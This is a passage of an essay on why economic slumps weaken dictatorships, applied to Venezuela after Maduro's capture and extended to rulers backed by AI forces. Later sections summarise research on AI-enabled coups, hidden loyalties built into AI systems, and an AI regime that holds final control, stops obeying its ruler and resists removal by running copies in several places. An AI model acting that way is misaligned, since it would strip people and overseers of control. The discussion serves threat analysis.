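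American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York for trial. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president two days later. According to B1 TV's *Delcy Rodriguez a fost învestită președinte interimar în Venezuela* (2026), the Supreme Court gave her a renewable 90-day mandate and the army backed her.

MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reports that Delcy Rodríguez's first 180 days as Venezuela's interim leader ran out in July, shortly after two earthquakes killed more than 2,500 people. Jurists quoted in Lombardi's *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela* (2026) said the constitution required her to step down and call elections, but she stayed in office. On 29 October she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but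 set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). Runrun.es' *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) reports that in November she told The New Yorker she had never wanted to take part in elections.

Foreign force removed Maduro after 12 years in which economic collapse had not driven him from power. Much of his ruling coalition remained in place but now had to cooperate with the United States. *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado* (Espinoza, 2026) describes a government under tutelage and opponents who blamed both Trump and Rodríguez for the lack of an election timetable.

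### Why a ruler with few supporters can survive a slump

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors explain such survival by the number of people a ruler has to satisfy. In their theory, a ruler keeps power by giving a winning coalition more than a challenger could offer it. If the coalition includes millions of voters, he cannot pay each of them much, so he can keep their support more cheaply with schools and a stable currency. But a ruler whose coalition consists of a few thousand officers and officials can pay them directly and neglect everyone else.

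Suppose government revenue falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. A ruler who needs 100,000 supporters and pays each $20,000 spends $2 billion on them, which he can still afford if he cuts other spending. A ruler who needs three million supporters and gives each benefits worth $2,000 must spend $6 billion, which he no longer has.

Supporters also have to consider what would happen to them under someone else. Leaving out public services, a supporter stays loyal when:

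*present reward > chance of a place under the challenger × reward the challenger offers*

If a challenger would pick 50,000 supporters from a million candidates, an officer who defects has a one in 20 chance of being picked. An officer who now gets $10,000 would therefore defect only if promised more than $200,000. Even if a slump cuts his reward to $5,000, the challenger would have to promise him more than $100,000 from the same depleted treasury.

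This calculation depends heavily on supporters' chances of keeping their jobs under a new ruler. Argentina's commanders could replace Viola in 1981 without much fear of losing their own positions, and Venezuela's officers backed Rodríguez within days of Maduro's capture. A ruler is much less safe when supporters can replace him together and keep their posts. The theory also leaves out that officers in the 1980s could leave government and still have an army to command, which mattered most to many of them.

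### Income that does not come from taxpayers

A ruler with oil can pay his supporters without taxing anyone, so a slump in the rest of the economy hurts him less. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that depend on such income. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, scholars have argued in hundreds of works that oil makes autocratic government, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth more likely.

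The link between oil and autocracy is less certain than the number of works on it suggests. Many oil states were autocratic before they found oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Oil income protects a ruler from a slump at home, but it is unreliable because it depends on a single price set abroad, as Maduro's experience showed.

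Oil income does not always lead rulers to neglect their people, either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt, which gave some oil-rich rulers a reason to spend on welfare even if they did not need their people's taxes.

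### Leaving instead of protesting

Wright argues that people are less likely to stay and demand democracy during a crisis if they can easily leave the country. Mugabe's opponents could go to South Africa, where GDP per head was more than eight times Zimbabwe's by 2006. In a survey of Zimbabweans in South Africa, 58 percent gave political reasons for leaving and 51 percent gave economic hardship, so the regime had lost many likely protesters. Almost three-quarters were supporting at least three people at home, who may have been less desperate as a result.

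To test this more widely, Wright studied up to 122 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2002. He could not directly observe how hard it was to leave, so he used the amount of trade predicted by a country's geography, the average income of countries within 2,000 kilometers, and past emigration. Geography is useful here because a dictator cannot change his country's location in response to a crisis.

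In countries among the least open to trade, the yearly chance of democratization was 1.5 percent without a crisis. It rose to 2.5 percent if output had been shrinking by 5 percent a year and to over 9 percent if it had been shrinking by 10 percent. In the more open countries, a crisis had no clear effect. Rich neighbors and heavy past emigration also weakened the link between crisis and democratization.

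The trade result shrinks and loses statistical significance once Wright controls for regime type (military, single-party or monarchy). Part of the pattern may therefore come from where each type of regime happened to be. With the same control, the result for neighbors' income holds for one measure of democratization but not the other. Zimbabwe is also an imperfect example, because Mugabe's opponents won the most votes in March 2008 despite the emigration. Having fewer protesters may have helped him stay in power afterward, but the violence seems to be the more direct reason.

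### How AI could make people less necessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the comparison with oil states. They argue that governments serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. Those people can refuse orders, and a ruler has to avoid harming too much of the population they come from.

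If AI did most productive work, governments could tax AI companies instead of workers. If it did most police and military work, few people would be in a position to refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it, because a government that kept relying on people might fall behind its rivals. They also argue that the need for educated workers helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies over two generations. A dictatorship with AI workers would have less reason to create an educated middle class.

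Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*: powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people produce income or can threaten their power. AI could remove both reasons. They expect its effect to be stronger than that of oil, because oil runs out and needs people to pump it, whereas AI keeps improving and could eventually manage itself.

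In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route to the same situation. A coup has always required many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. With advanced AI, a head of government or company executive could replace those people with systems loyal only to him. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into systems that others would later deploy, or keep the most capable systems for a small group. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups and giving several institutions oversight of it.

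These arguments describe incentives and abilities, and no country has yet tested them. They also assume that AI will keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. That is especially doubtful in an economic crisis, when a country may be unable to buy the next generation of chips.

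Existing institutions could also limit the effect. Drago and Laine accept that Norway used its oil to benefit its people, helped by the stable democracy and capable bureaucracy it had before the oil. But this does little to help people who already live under a dictatorship.

### Protest without workers or soldiers

A general strike hurts a government because work stops. In 1981 and 1982 a few thousand Bolivian miners won concessions from Torrelio because tin was one of the country's main sources of dollars. If machines had run the mines, the miners could still have marched on La Paz, but tin exports would have continued.

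AI forces would also make protests less likely to succeed. Cameras and intercepted messages could identify organizers before a crowd gathered, and there would be no soldiers who might hesitate to fire on their neighbors. In Burke and Leigh's model, people weigh the likely gain from protest against the likely loss. Suppose the gain is worth 10 and AI forces reduce the chance of success from 30 percent to 5 percent. The largest loss from a failed protest that people would accept then falls from about 4.3 to about 0.5.

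A slump could do little to reduce the risk of protesting, because the main risk would be prison or death if the protest failed. Sabotage might be more effective than a march. Bolivian peasants put pressure on governments by blocking roads, and people could similarly cut power lines or block deliveries to data centers. Their success would depend on how well the AI forces could guard long stretches of cable and road.

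East Germany built a wall partly because it was losing workers it needed. A ruler with AI workers would lose little if discontented people left, and might even encourage them to go. But if AI had also replaced workers in neighboring countries, migrants would find few jobs there, and those governments might close their borders. By Wright's reasoning, people who cannot leave have more reason to protest, though many might give up when faced with AI forces.

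### Business owners and suppliers

Bolivia's mine owners and the growers of Santa Cruz helped weaken García Meza because his government depended on industries they controlled. AI would not remove this kind of dependence, but it might concentrate it, so that the regime would depend heavily on the owner of the company that supplied its AI systems and very little on shopkeepers or textile manufacturers.

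The owner of an AI company could withhold updates or shut off access, which would do more damage than moving money abroad. But a ruler could guard against this by seizing the company, training his own systems or making the owner rich. Chile's government kept indebted firms loyal by selling them cheap dollars, and a ruler could similarly offer an AI company cheap electricity and public contracts.

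The ruler's position is weaker if the AI systems run in another country. A foreign supplier might withdraw because its government ordered it to, or because the regime could not pay. A slump could then deprive the regime of AI directly, much as default deprived governments of foreign loans in the 1980s. A large country with its own AI industry would be less vulnerable.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lose their jobs to AI and live on government payments, the state gains economic power over them. Chileans on the emergency work schemes could lose their places for protesting, but they were a minority of the workforce. In a largely automated economy, most of the population could be in that position.

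### Quarrels among the people in charge

Economic trouble made officers disagree about policy and about whether governing was worth the harm it did to the armed forces. AI forces would have no careers or pensions to protect and no barracks to return to. If one ruler controlled all of them, most of the pressure that such disagreements put on a regime would disappear.

The earlier example of a crackdown shows the difference. A ruler values a failed crackdown at −20 and a negotiated exit at 0, and power itself is worth 10. If AI forces gave him a 95 percent chance of success, he would use force as long as:

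*0.95 × value of power − 0.05 × 20 > 0*

He would therefore fight unless power was worth less than about 1.05 to him. A slump would have to destroy nine-tenths of what he gained from ruling before he preferred to leave. In the original example, officers who put their chances at three in four would negotiate once power was worth less than about 6.7.

Control might be divided, however, with Argentina's army, navy and air force each having AI forces that answered to its own commander. A quarrel over the succession or a shrinking budget would then be more dangerous than in 1981. Officers often avoid fighting one another because they fear splitting the army, and their troops may refuse to fire on fellow soldiers. Using machines would remove the risk that troops refuse and might reduce the fear of a split.

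The transition from soldiers to AI could also be unstable. If officers expect AI to take their jobs, they have a reason to overthrow the ruler while they still command troops. A recession might make this more likely, because a ruler short of money would be tempted to dismiss soldiers faster. Even after the transition, he would depend on whoever could change the AI systems' instructions. A few engineers might have as much power to remove him as the garrison commanders of Santa Cruz had in 1981, though he could watch so few people much more closely.

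### Dollars, chips and electricity

A shortage of foreign currency is the form of economic pressure most likely to still affect a regime if machines replace its soldiers, and it could even become more important. A government can feed soldiers with local crops and pay them for a while with money it prints, but most countries would have to import the processors, sensors and batteries that the machines need.

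Suppose a ruler has 50,000 armed drones that cost $20,000 each, and a fifth of them wear out every year. Replacing them costs $200 million a year, which is 5 percent of export income if the country exports $4 billion of goods. If a slump halves exports, the share rises to 10 percent. The ruler can still afford the replacements by importing less food and medicine, so an ordinary balance-of-payments crisis would hurt the population long before it weakened his forces.

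An embargo would be more serious, because money would not help if nobody would sell. During the Falklands War, Argentina had only five air-launched Exocet missiles, and France stopped delivering the rest of its order. The ruler in this example would still have 80 percent of his drones after one year without replacements, 51 percent after three and 33 percent after five. He would lose drones more slowly than he could lose soldiers, who can desert within weeks of losing their pay. He could also stockpile beforehand, smuggle parts or find another supplier.

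Economic failures would therefore affect such a ruler in very different ways:

| Failure | Effect on the population | Effect on a ruler with AI forces |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Lost wages | Small if the state taxes AI companies instead |
| Failed harvest | Hunger | Small unless unrest overwhelms the forces |
| Hyperinflation | Lost savings and pay | Small if he holds dollars |
| Fall in export income | Fewer imported goods | Small at first, since he can give parts priority |
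| Embargo on chips and parts | Perhaps slight for a time | Gradual loss of his forces |
| Failure of the power grid | Blackouts | Immediate if the forces have no separate supply |

In the 1980s it was harder for a regime to shield its armed forces from an economic crisis that hurt civilians. Hyperinflation ruined sergeants as well as civilians, and firms that could not import parts dismissed workers whose relatives served in the army. AI forces would weaken these connections. A ruler could build separate power plants for his data centers and leave the cities without electricity.

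The separation would not be complete while people still mined the metals, repaired the grid and made the machines. No country now makes the most advanced chips entirely on its own. A dictator might therefore have to keep perhaps a few hundred thousand skilled people content, at home or abroad, but most of the population would still have no leverage.

Foreign governments could use the regime's dependence on imports as leverage, as the IMF did with Bolivia's need for loans in 1981. They might ask for free elections, but they might also ask for military bases or cheap minerals. Ten months after Maduro's capture, Venezuela's new leaders had cooperated with the United States but still had no election date.

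### A regime run by AI

A human ruler with AI forces would still age and need a successor, and he might care about his family's safety or his reputation abroad. Opponents could offer him exile and an amnesty. Chile's officers accepted a timetable partly because they hoped to win the vote and expected to keep much of their power if they lost. A ruler with AI forces would have less need to negotiate, but he might eventually want to retire safely.

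In an AI regime, by contrast, AI systems would hold final control, even if people still held office. This might happen gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, with officials relying on AI for decisions they could no longer check. It might also result from a human seizure of power. A ruler who had dismissed the people who could stop him would have few people left to stop his own AI systems if they turned against him or simply stopped obeying.

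Most of the ways economic crisis weakened military rule in the 1980s would have even less effect on a regime run by AI systems. It would have no officers to pay and no need to please business owners unless they controlled something it required. Copies of the same system would not compete for promotion, although systems with different goals or makers might come into conflict. The regime would probably respond quickly to a shortage of chips or electricity, but its response could make people worse off, for example if it diverted power from hospitals to data centers.

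It is also unclear what giving up power would mean for an AI regime. Officers in Uruguay could return to their barracks with their pensions and institution intact. An AI regime might have no private life to return to and no reason to trust a promise that its successors would leave it running. Removing it by force would also be harder than capturing one man, because copies could run in several places. Even Maduro's capture left in place a government that could replace him within two days.

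Under a regime indifferent to popular welfare, mass unemployment could continue without creating any pressure for change, even if the regime were not hostile to people. In the less extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be rich and still have almost no influence over what the government did. Their prosperity would then last only as long as the regime kept providing it.

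### A regime that did value welfare

An AI regime that valued people's welfare could change policy in response to rising unemployment or child mortality without being forced to by protest or bankruptcy, even if the people affected had no way to threaten it. Some human autocrats have partly done this. Child health improved greatly under Oman's ruler without him giving up power, although Eibl and Hertog's explanation suggests that fear of revolt contributed.

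A regime that really valued popular welfare might also overcome the distrust in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, where people doubt that a ruler will keep his promises after a crisis. Such a regime would not want to break its promises, and if people could confirm this, they would have less economic reason to demand control of the government. Confirming it would be very difficult, however, because an indifferent regime would also have good reason to behave generously for as long as it feared unrest.

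Good intentions would not guarantee good policy either. Martínez de Hoz thought the tablita would make Argentina more prosperous, and his secure position let him keep it too long. An AI regime could make the same mistake if it misunderstood the economy. It could also misunderstand welfare. If it measured welfare by income and health, it might see nothing wrong with banning unions or closing newspapers, even though unions and newspapers would be the quickest ways for it to learn that its measurements were wrong.

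Whether a regime that cared about living standards would give up power because of economic failure depends on what else it valued. If it cared only about living standards, it would leave only if it expected someone else to govern better, and having just misjudged the economy, it might misjudge that too. If it also valued people's right to choose their government, it could hold elections while the economy was doing well and accept the result, so people could remove it without a crisis. Uruguay's officers accepted defeat in this way in the 1980 plebiscite on their proposed constitution.
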